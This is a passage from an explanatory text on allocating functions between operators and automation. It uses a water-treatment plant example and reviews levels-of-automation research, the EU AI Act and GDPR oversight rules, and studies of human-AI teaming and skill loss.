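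Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic process-control simulators, thought it was too late for that. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports that several airlines wrote policies around a strict hierarchy of levels and then abandoned them. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently, in many combinations that do not form a hierarchy. The airlines instead let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. Engineers automating oil drilling had a similar experience after reviewing both ten-level scales over five or six meetings. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone found the idea useful, nobody said yes.

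Silence at one workshop is weak evidence, and the airlines still decide what each system should do, even though they gave up a single ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning's stronger argument is about whether the level of automation predicts how well operators will perform and how much they will notice, as designers would like it to. Only four of the 18 studies in a leading 2014 meta-analysis used participants other than students. Those four, together with a later experiment on licensed nuclear operators, showed little consistent effect of level. Five studies of such different jobs can't show that levels have no effect in complex work, but they make it risky to apply results from students with a few hours' training to such work.

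Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich object to starting with levels of automation, which record who does what. They want designers to begin with how the parties depend on each other. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises their method, coactive design, as defining automation by its interaction with people. Designers using coactive design check whether each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary.

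At the water plant, level 5 means that the operator must approve the dose. It does not specify whether the operator can see the river data behind the recommendation, whether the software will prompt again in ten minutes, or how the operator can report that the analyser is open for cleaning. Two plants could both be at level 5 and differ on all three, and an operator at one of them might be approving doses without seeing the data.

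The people who built the scales conceded a good deal in their replies. Sheridan had never meant the levels as design guidance, and he doubted that function allocation could become a science and expected it to remain a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach more firmly, arguing that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. His version uses the degree of automation, meaning its overall amount, which rises with higher levels and later stages.

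In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley keeps levels of automation but gives them a smaller role in her model of how people oversee autonomous systems. The model also includes adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during operation, and granularity of control, which is how detailed the person's instructions are. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she has the designer choose a level for each function.

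None of these replies depends on giving a whole system one number. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a level predicts, and designers can use levels to describe what each function requires of a person before that is settled. Kaber reached a similar position, recommending the ten-level table for early sketches of who could do what, and coactive design, among other methods, for detailed design and testing.

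### Levels for the water plant

The table gives a first set of levels for the plant, using Sheridan and Verplank's numbers. It splits the choice of dose into two rows and adds one for the outlet valve. For monitoring functions, the number mainly describes what the operator can see.

| Function | Level | The person's part | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chlorine sensor | 7 | Operator sees every reading | Readings continue |
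| Detect an abnormal value | 7 | Operator gets an alarm at 0.6 and a message when the dose reaches its maximum | Alarm keeps sounding |
| Diagnose the cause | 2 | Operator checks a full list of known causes | No diagnosis |
| List the options | 2 | Operator reads a list that the managers wrote in advance | List stays on the screen |
| Choose a dose within the range | 7 | Operator sees each change | Dosing continues |
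| Choose a dose above the maximum | 5 | Plant manager approves or refuses | Dose stays at the maximum |
| Move the pump | 7 | Operator sees the actual pump speed | Pump follows the chosen dose |
| Verify the result | 1 | Operator tests a sample by hand | No check |
| Close the outlet valve | 6 | Operator may cancel | Valve closes |

The nine levels average 4.9. Describing the plant as "at about level 5" would suggest that the software acts only after a person approves, which is true of one function in nine.

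The last column gives the reason for choosing consent or veto. A dose above the maximum could harm people, so the software should not go ahead if a manager fails to answer. It can request consent as soon as the dose reaches its maximum, three and a half hours before the last moment for a remedy, which is enough time to wake somebody up. With the outlet valve, the danger lies in doing nothing, because leaving it open could send unsafe water to the town, while the plant would lose a few hours of stored water if the valve were closed by mistake.

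A person with a veto needs enough time to find out whether to use it. In the storm, the chlorine reading falls by 0.1 an hour. If the software announces the closure at 0.45, the operator has half an hour before the reading reaches the legal minimum of 0.4. A hand test takes about 15 minutes, so the operator can check whether the chlorine is really low and cancel the closure only if the analyser is wrong.

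The list of options stays at level 2 because the managers can write it in advance and include slowing the flow and closing the valve. The operator and the software then don't have to generate options together at three in the morning.

Verification is at level 1 so that it does not depend on the analyser. But at level 1 the hand test is missed if the operator forgets it, so it needs a fixed time in every shift.

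## Deciding whether a person or a machine performs a function

The levels in the last table are provisional because they are based on the assumption that software should have a part in most of the nine functions. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) gave the NRC a procedure for deciding whether software should have a part in a function by answering questions in a fixed order.

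A design team first asks whether a machine must perform the function. It must if the surroundings would injure a person, if the work needs speed or analysis beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy requires automation. The team then asks whether a person must perform it, as may be required by a law, a labour agreement, or the principle that people keep the basic decisions about what the plant produces and when it starts and stops. The team compares the two only after answering both questions. If neither is clearly better at the whole function, the team splits it into steps and assigns them separately. The team considers cost and the preferences of managers and crew last.

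This order avoids unnecessary comparisons. If a gauge is in a room with lethal radiation, designers don't need to compare the cost of having an operator read it with the cost of using a sensor.

Pulliam and colleagues also rate the person and the machine separately, so that a function both would perform badly goes back to the engineers for redesign. A plain comparison would give it to the less bad performer. The ratings are expert judgements, because the team has no reliable tool for predicting how well people will perform. A small group of engineers and human factors specialists makes a provisional decision in a few minutes per function, and a stricter review follows.

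At the water plant, the early questions settle only two of the nine functions. Safety policy gives control of the outlet valve to the software, because the valve has to close even if the operator is busy elsewhere. The decision to exceed the maximum dose stays with the manager, because it depends on how much risk the plant accepts. Hazard doesn't settle any of the nine, though it would settle who closes the valve on a leaking chlorine cylinder. Speed doesn't either, because the operator has 90 minutes even in the storm.

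### What the law requires a person to be able to do

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, has the current text. Under Article 14, the company that supplies the system must enable the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
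- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

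In a July 2026 amendment, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

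The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, so the plant's software might qualify if it counts as AI, but a simple control formula might not count. For the system to halt in a safe state, its stop button would then have to close the outlet valve as well as stop the pump. Otherwise, untreated water would keep flowing to the tanks.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example would be the water company using software alone to decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still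 obtain human intervention, put their own view and contest the decision. Guidelines from European data protection authorities count human involvement only if the person involved has the authority and competence to change the outcome, which excludes a clerk who approves a list without reviewing it.

This wording still applies, although the European Commission has proposed weakening it. An early 2026 draft of the member states' position dropped the proposed change to Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi. Member states agreed their position on other GDPR changes and the rest of the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

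The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have controls they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get further input from an operator. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and the word "appropriate" leaves the department considerable discretion.

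Apart from the two-person check, these rules rarely specify who or what performs a function. They mostly require that a person be able to do certain things alongside the machine, with the screens, time and authority to do them. In the nuclear method, such a requirement counts as a "partly yes", so the team splits the function and assigns the override separately.

### Fitts's list and its critics

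When law, speed and hazard do not determine whether a person or a machine should perform a function, the oldest guide is the comparison of people and machines that Fitts and his colleagues drew up in 1951. The table is a shortened form of the version in Inagaki (2003), *Adaptive Automation*.

| People did better at | Machines of the time did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
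| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Machines still do everything in the right-hand column better than people, but the left-hand column has not aged well. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by NRC staff, notes that AI now rivals or exceeds people at some tasks once considered uniquely human, and suggests that a fixed list may no longer have a role in allocation. The staff looked for better methods published since 1983 and found that many were still qualitative and descriptive.

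Other objections would apply even to an up-to-date list. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people and machines is a mistake because they are complementary. He reasoned that anyone who can describe a task precisely enough to make the comparison can usually build a machine to do it, and the comparison then favours the machine. Harold Price, a co-author of the nuclear method, complained in 1985 that the list was too general and had no numbers. Sheridan later made the related point that designers need data for the particular context and mostly cannot get it.

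In their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title plays on "men are better at, machines are better at", Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised the idea that a designer can simply swap a machine in for a person. They argued that automation creates new tasks for people and new ways to fail. They wanted designers to focus less on who does what and more on how people and machines can get along together.

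Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2014). They judged it by criteria that scientists apply to theories, such as simplicity and generality, and concluded that it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that machines take over a function once they perform it better than people do.

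This is hard to dispute as a historical account. The plant bought its dosing software because it doses better than the operator. But the managers could not tell from this that someone would have to watch for the dose reaching its maximum, which is the kind of consequence Dekker and Woods had in mind. The list can help a designer choose whether a person or a machine performs a function, provided the designer then adds the work this choice creates to the list of functions.

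### Skill, rules and uncertainty

It is more useful to consider how someone does the task and how much uncertainty it involves. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, starts from Jens Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour. In skill-based work, such as holding an aircraft level, a trained person corrects small errors almost without thinking. In rule-based work, the person recognises a situation and follows a procedure. In knowledge-based work, no procedure fits, and the person reasons from an understanding of how things behave. Cummings adds expertise, which comes from applying knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has handled many failures is more expert than one who has flown the same hours without any.

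Skill-based work is the best candidate for automation, but only if the sensors are reliable, because the machine corrects the difference between the measured state and the intended one. People have trouble sustaining the attention this work requires for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Rule-based work is a possible candidate if the rules are well tested, though the machine may choose the wrong procedure when its sensors give misleading readings. Cummings assigned knowledge-based and expert work to people with computer support, because in 2014 computers could not reason well about situations that their programmers had not foreseen.

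Progress in AI has made that last judgement out of date, so designers now need to test the particular system instead of ruling out its whole category. The advice about uncertainty is still useful, because good reasoning does not make up for a faulty analyser.

At the plant, adjusting the dose in a dry week is a skill-based task with a reliable sensor and few surprises, so it suits the software. Diagnosing falling chlorine in a storm suits the operator better, because the cause might be the river, a blocked filter or the analyser itself, and the operator can walk over and look. A function can also change category within an hour. When the technician opens the analyser for cleaning, the software loses its only measurement and dosing becomes guesswork.

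### Putting a price on mistakes

Sometimes a person and a machine can both do a job acceptably but make different mistakes. *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares them by expected cost, the cost of each kind of mistake multiplied by how often it happens.

Suppose 1% of the plant's chlorine checks coincide with a real fault. The operator catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal checks. The software catches 97% but raises a false alarm on 10%. A false alarm causes a loss of 10 units, and a missed fault causes a loss of *M*.

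In 1,000 checks there are 10 faults and 990 normal readings.

- The operator misses 1 fault and raises 49.5 false alarms, at a cost of *M* + 495.
- The software misses 0.3 of a fault and raises 99 false alarms, at a cost of 0.3*M* + 990.

The costs are equal when 0.7*M* = 495, so *M* is about 707. The operator is the cheaper detector if a missed fault costs less than that, and the software is cheaper if it costs more.

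The general formula is

*M* = cost of a false alarm × (normal checks ÷ faults) × (difference in false-alarm rates ÷ difference in detection rates)

which here is 10 × 99 × (0.05 ÷ 0.07), or 707 again. The middle term has a large effect. If only one check in 1,000 coincided with a fault, the changeover would rise to about 7,100, because the software would be raising its extra false alarms for the sake of very few faults.

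If each false alarm makes the operator do one 15-minute hand test, the software is the better choice for detecting faults when missing one is worse than doing about 71 of these tests, or 18 hours of work. Sending badly dosed water to a whole town must be worse than that, so the software should do the detecting.

The calculation assumes that each false alarm costs the same. If the software checked once a minute, it would raise about 143 false alarms a day, and the operator could not test the water after each one or take them all seriously. The plant would have to check less often, or have the software raise an alarm only after several bad readings in a row.

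### Whether the pair beats the better partner

The plant could use both the operator and the software, and act when either raises an alarm or only when both do. If their mistakes are independent, acting on either alarm catches 99.7% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 14.5%, while requiring both catches 87.3% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The table gives the cost per 1,000 checks.

| Arrangement | A miss costs 500 | A miss costs 1,000 | A miss costs 2,000 |
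|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 995 | 1,495 | 2,495 |
| Software alone | 1,140 | 1,290 | 1,590 |
| Both must agree | 685 | 1,320 | 2,590 |
| Either is enough | 1,451 | 1,466 | 1,496 |

In theory, requiring alarms from both the operator and the software is cheapest until a miss costs about 970. The software alone is cheapest from there to 1,650, and above that it is cheapest to act on an alarm from either one. The operator alone is never the cheapest option.

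A person and a machine working together often do worse than they would if their mistakes were independent. An operator who has seen the software's verdict tends to be swayed by it, and if both rely on the same faulty analyser, both will be wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairing tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was, presumably because people overruled the AI when it was right. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved making a decision. They did better on creating things such as text or images, but only about a tenth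 of the results came from such tasks.

Those experiments used AI that is now several years old. Two later trials are consistent with the finding, though newer models have since surpassed the ones they used too. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors using their usual resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), 1,298 members of the British public assessed medical scenarios. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in under 34.5%, no better than people without them. Many users left out details or failed to pick up the right answer when the model offered it.

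If the pattern holds, better AI will make pairing a person with a machine a poor choice for more decisions, at least where the person adds no information. People who do have information to add can help a great deal. Cummings describes an experiment in which one operator directed several robots on a search under high uncertainty. Letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50% over the automation alone.

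### Dividing the work by case

All of this assumes that the same arrangement always applies, but Inagaki points out that pilots change the arrangement during a flight. They usually steer and control the climb themselves during take-off, leave the climb to the automation a little later, and often hand over both while cruising. A designer who had to assign each function to either the pilot or the automation for the whole flight would have only four possible designs, none of them practical.

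Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a well-tested example of dividing a single function by case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the riskier images, marks on suspicious areas. No woman got a result from the software alone.

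| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, are the best evidence of what screening missed. The trial's main purpose was to show that the AI group would not have notably more of them. That group had 12% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. False alarms were no more common, and in an interim analysis the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

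The gain in detection therefore comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only slightly from fewer missed ones. Some of the 76 may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble. The trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. Dividing the work between them saved nearly half of the reading without any sign of harm, a strong result for a screening service short of radiologists.

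The sorting made this possible, and so did having a radiologist look at the images even when the software scored a woman's cancer as low risk. An organisation that sends the easy cases to a machine without a person checking them relies entirely on the machine to identify which cases are easy.

### What workers want to keep

The nuclear method uses the crew's preferences only when its other questions don't settle whether a person or a machine should perform a function. Two surveys suggest what workers would ask for if consulted earlier.

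Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about the tasks in their own jobs. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where the AI does the task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the task depends on the person throughout. Workers favoured handing 46.1% of the tasks to AI agents, mostly to free time for more valuable work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, H3 was the level workers wanted most often, and they generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

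Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI, and placed the 1,535 answers on a five-level scale of automation. The median answer was level 3, where the AI produces the work but needs the developer's consent. Another 26% of the answers went further, with 10% accepting only a veto over the AI's work and 16% accepting full automation.

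The developers were most willing to delegate testing and security checks, and least willing to delegate mentoring, communication and learning. The odds of their accepting a higher level of delegation for these three were a third of those for coding. They were almost as reluctant to delegate design and planning. One developer didn't want AI to lead there because a misunderstanding at that stage could derail a whole project.

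Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work at all, even if they welcomed its suggestions. Those who identified strongly with a task were less likely to let AI decide without their approval, but developers were more likely to allow this when a task was demanding. The measured characteristics of the tasks and developers explained only 7% of the variation in the answers, and adding the differences between individuals raised this to 49%. If a manager sets one level of automation for a whole team, it will therefore probably suit only some of its members.

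Neither survey measures whether people or machines do the work better. The developers came from one company that encourages AI use, and only about 15% of those invited replied. The answers about accountability still matter for allocation, because someone accountable for a result has good reason to want a say in it. At the plant, an operator accountable for bad water has the same reason to want the veto on the outlet valve.

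When either a person or a machine could do the work well, Pulliam and colleagues' method deliberately gives some of it to the operators, who are on shift and paid anyway, so that they have a satisfying job and keep track of what the plant is doing. This work should not be trivial, demeaning, or so hard that it leads to mistakes. Choosing a dose within the safe range meets these criteria, so it can provide the weekly hour of manual practice that operators need, according to Bainbridge's argument.

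| Function | What settles it | Performer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the chlorine sensor | Machine clearly better at steady repetition | Software |
| Detect an abnormal value | A miss costs far more than a false alarm | Software or operator, whichever notices |
| Diagnose the cause | Uncertainty, and evidence the software lacks | Operator |
| List the options | Some lie outside the software's reach | Managers, in advance |
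| Choose a dose within the range | Skill-based work with a reliable sensor | Software, except for the operator's weekly hour |
| Choose a dose above the maximum | Decision about acceptable risk | Plant manager |
| Move the pump | Either can do it, so it follows the choice of dose | Software, except in the same hour |
| Verify the result | Needs a check that does not use the analyser | Operator |
| Close the outlet valve | Must happen even if nobody answers | Software, unless the operator cancels |

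The table applies only while the analyser is working. On mornings when the sensor is removed for cleaning, the operator takes over the functions in the first two rows and chooses the dose, testing the water by hand until the technician has put the sensor back.

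## Weighing routine gains against losses when the automation fails

The more of the dosing the software does, the better the plant will probably run on ordinary nights, and the worse it will probably run when the software stops or a storm requires more chlorine than the software is allowed to add.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their example is a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A highly automated version is expected to make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but to leave them worse off than a simpler version would when it makes a mistake.

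How far to automate depends on when people's ability to recover from automation failures starts to suffer. If it suffers only at very high degrees of automation, a designer can automate almost that far with little loss, but if it suffers from the first step, every improvement in routine operation makes recovery worse.

### Ranking degrees of automation

To measure the trade-off, researchers have to rank systems by degree of automation. The table applies their rules for levels and stages to some possible versions of the dosing software.

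| System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests three doses | Suggests one dose | B, which has a higher level at the same stage |
| Diagnoses the cause | Diagnoses the cause and suggests a dose | B, which also covers a later stage |
| Lists possible causes | Names the cause and sets the dose | B, on both counts |
| Names the cause but suggests no dose | Lists possible causes and suggests three doses | Unknown |

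In the last row, System A does more of the analysis and System B does more of the choosing. Nobody knows how much help with choosing is equivalent to a complete diagnosis, so the two can't be ranked. Degrees of automation only give an order, like finishing places in a race without the times.

This limits what the plant's managers can predict from the research. Suppose they let the software diagnose faults by itself but only recommend doses. The new system would be more automated than the present one at analysis and less automated at choosing doses, so they could not use studies of the degree of automation to predict which system's failure would be harder to recover from.

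Ranking automation by level is harder still outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, went back to a 1998 nuclear simulator experiment in which three specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by level. They tried to reproduce these levels from the number of automatic actions, how long the actions lasted and how much the operators did by hand. None of their calculations matched the specialists' classification, and they could have given a scenario almost any level by choosing a different calculation.

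### Automating one function at a time

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber tested their ten levels on a simulated task and also measured how well people recovered from several automation failures. Because the levels assign each function separately, the researchers could link gains and losses to particular functions.

Automating implementation helped people most, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people who had been removed from implementation recovered less well. Automating selection reduced workload and improved awareness more than it improved performance.

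At the plant, implementation means changing the pump's speed, and the designer gave that job to whoever chooses the dose. Endsley and Kaber's result is a reason to reconsider that choice, because an operator who never adjusts the pump may lose something that seeing its speed on a screen does not replace. However, the result comes from one experiment on a laboratory task, with no real water supply at stake.

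### Eighteen experiments together

A 2014 meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by result, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly.

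They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 when they agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. To find it, take every possible pair of conditions and calculate

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied in the first ranking × pairs not tied in the second)

Suppose researchers tested the plant's three arrangements (dosing by hand, software that advises and software that acts), and only the last kept the chlorine significantly closer to target. Two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and the third is tied on results, so tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or +0.82.

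The table shows the averages across experiments. The middle column gives the number of experiments in which each measure rose, showed no relation, or fell as automation increased.

| Measure | Rose / no relation / fell | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 12 / 3 / 1 | +0.51 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 3 / 5 / 0 | +0.29 |
| Main task, after a return to manual work | 1 / 3 / 5 | −0.34 |
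| Workload that people reported | 2 / 4 / 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 2 / 4 / 5 | −0.29 |

The routine gain is the firmest result, as 12 of 16 experiments showed a gain. Five of nine experiments found a loss after a failure. The evidence for reduced workload is the weakest. Its test statistic of −1.28 falls short of the meta-analysis's cutoff of −1.36, so the average reduction could be due to chance.

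Rankings also discard information. In one of the experiments, experienced air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand. The difference could have been chance (*p* = 0.14), so the ranking treats the two conditions as equal. If small experiments often fail to detect a loss, rankings will make it look smaller than it is.

A single ranking can also hide the cause of a loss. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the tau between automation and recovery is +0.03, practically zero, although they found that removing people from implementation harmed recovery. This is probably because people take part in implementation only at levels 1, 2 and 4 of their scale. The computer always does it from level 5 upwards, so further automation takes no more of that work away.

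### A boundary at the choice of action

The most quoted finding of the meta-analysis comes from six experiments that compared systems on either side of the line between analysing information and selecting an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual work, a much steeper trade-off than in the whole set.

The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation and so are better prepared to take over. They concluded that a medium degree of automation is not necessarily the best compromise. They would keep the operator involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovering from automation failures matters.

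The −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual work. The tau was −0.82 in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) and −1 in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011). The same three Berlin researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. A third experiment that found no relation would have weakened the average to about −0.6.

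Lost situation awareness also doesn't easily explain the damage. In the sleep-loss experiment, recovery got worse with more automation, but situation awareness did not. Endsley and Kaber found higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The boundary may well be real, but two experiments from one laboratory are not enough to set its position in a design standard.

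### The dispute over professional operators

Of the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students as participants, only the one on air traffic controllers measured a return to manual work. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the trade-off between routine gains and losses when automation fails on licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

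Eight crews of three worked in a full-scale control room simulator with four degrees of automation, from manual procedures to ones that a computer largely ran. In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor system, and one valve stuck open. The crew had to close another valve to block the same line. After a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown, the crew had to deal with the faulty valve again.

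The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. They handled the stuck valve no worse, and their workload did not change. In an earlier experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed, the participants, mostly engineers working alone, followed procedures more efficiently when these were automated and showed no loss of awareness or performance after a failure.

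Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2019 study:

- A valve failed, but the procedure software kept working. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well improve their response to one.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and the study gave this little weight.
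- Eight crews may have been too few to show a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine gains with losses after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the concern about the number of crews, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect. They again found none on response time or task performance. They also doubted the operators' ratings, since crews may have disliked the new system or been unused to it.

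Endsley sided with Wickens in 2024 but disagreed with the objection about the valve. She argued that real failures typically involve situations the automation cannot handle. She added that crews who met a stuck valve in every scenario would soon expect one. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that in later scenarios many crews still failed to find the remedy or were slow to apply it. They also defended their measure of awareness, arguing that no properly validated measure exists for process control.

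The objection about awareness is the most damaging, because the most surprising result depends on that measure. The reanalysis fairly answers the objection about sample size, though finding no effect on these crews, with this procedure system, does not rule one out elsewhere. Endsley's other evidence is a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which she attributed to lost situation awareness or being out of the loop. These cases prove that experienced pilots can be caught out, but the list contains only flights that went wrong, so it can't establish how often this happens or whether less automation would have saved more flights than it lost.

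The definition of failure matters for the plant too. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions that are too narrow or too broad limit what a model of human performance can explain. Dosing software that crashes has failed by any definition. But a designer also needs to plan for times when the software works as designed and the operator still has to step in, such as when a storm uses up chlorine faster than the maximum dose can replace it.

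Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control environment and found that workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, but a middle level brought much of the benefit. A disruption is not a failure of the automation, so the study supports the routine gains more than it tests the losses when automation fails. Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces.

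### When the early stages fail

A 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control gives a reason for caution about automating even the early stages, which the boundary finding might suggest is fairly safe. The 192 participants had to keep aircraft apart. One kind of automation highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, and left people to resolve the conflicts. A more advanced kind resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one kind and some had both, and the automation failed once.

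| What participants had | What failed | Missed failures, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Resolution | (baseline) |
| Both | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points more |

People who had both the highlighting and the resolution system noticed a failure of the resolution system 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only that system, because the highlighting still marked the conflict. But participants who had only the highlighting were far more likely to miss its failure than the baseline group were to miss theirs. They had apparently come to rely on the highlighting to tell them where to look, and they overlooked aircraft that were not highlighted.

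Noticing a failure is different from doing the task by hand afterwards, so this does not directly contradict the meta-analysis. But it means that the lower degree of automation is not always safer. At the plant, the alarm at 0.6 plays the same role as the highlighting. If the analyser drifts and the alarm stays silent, an operator who waits for alarms has no reason to look, and being free to choose the dose does not help.

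### Losing the skill itself

Experiments that last a few hours can show the effects of not paying attention to a process, but not the loss of skill from lack of practice. Testing Bainbridge's warning about fading skill requires evidence from people who have used automation at work for months.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

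Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, three months of using it for part of their work was enough to make them worse at finding adenomas without it.

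Something other than the AI may have caused the decline, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, which may have left the doctors more hurried or tired. In the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients would explain that more readily than lost skill. The study is still a good reason to check for skill loss elsewhere, but it can't support a reliable estimate of how fast skills decline.

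### What the plant's designer can infer

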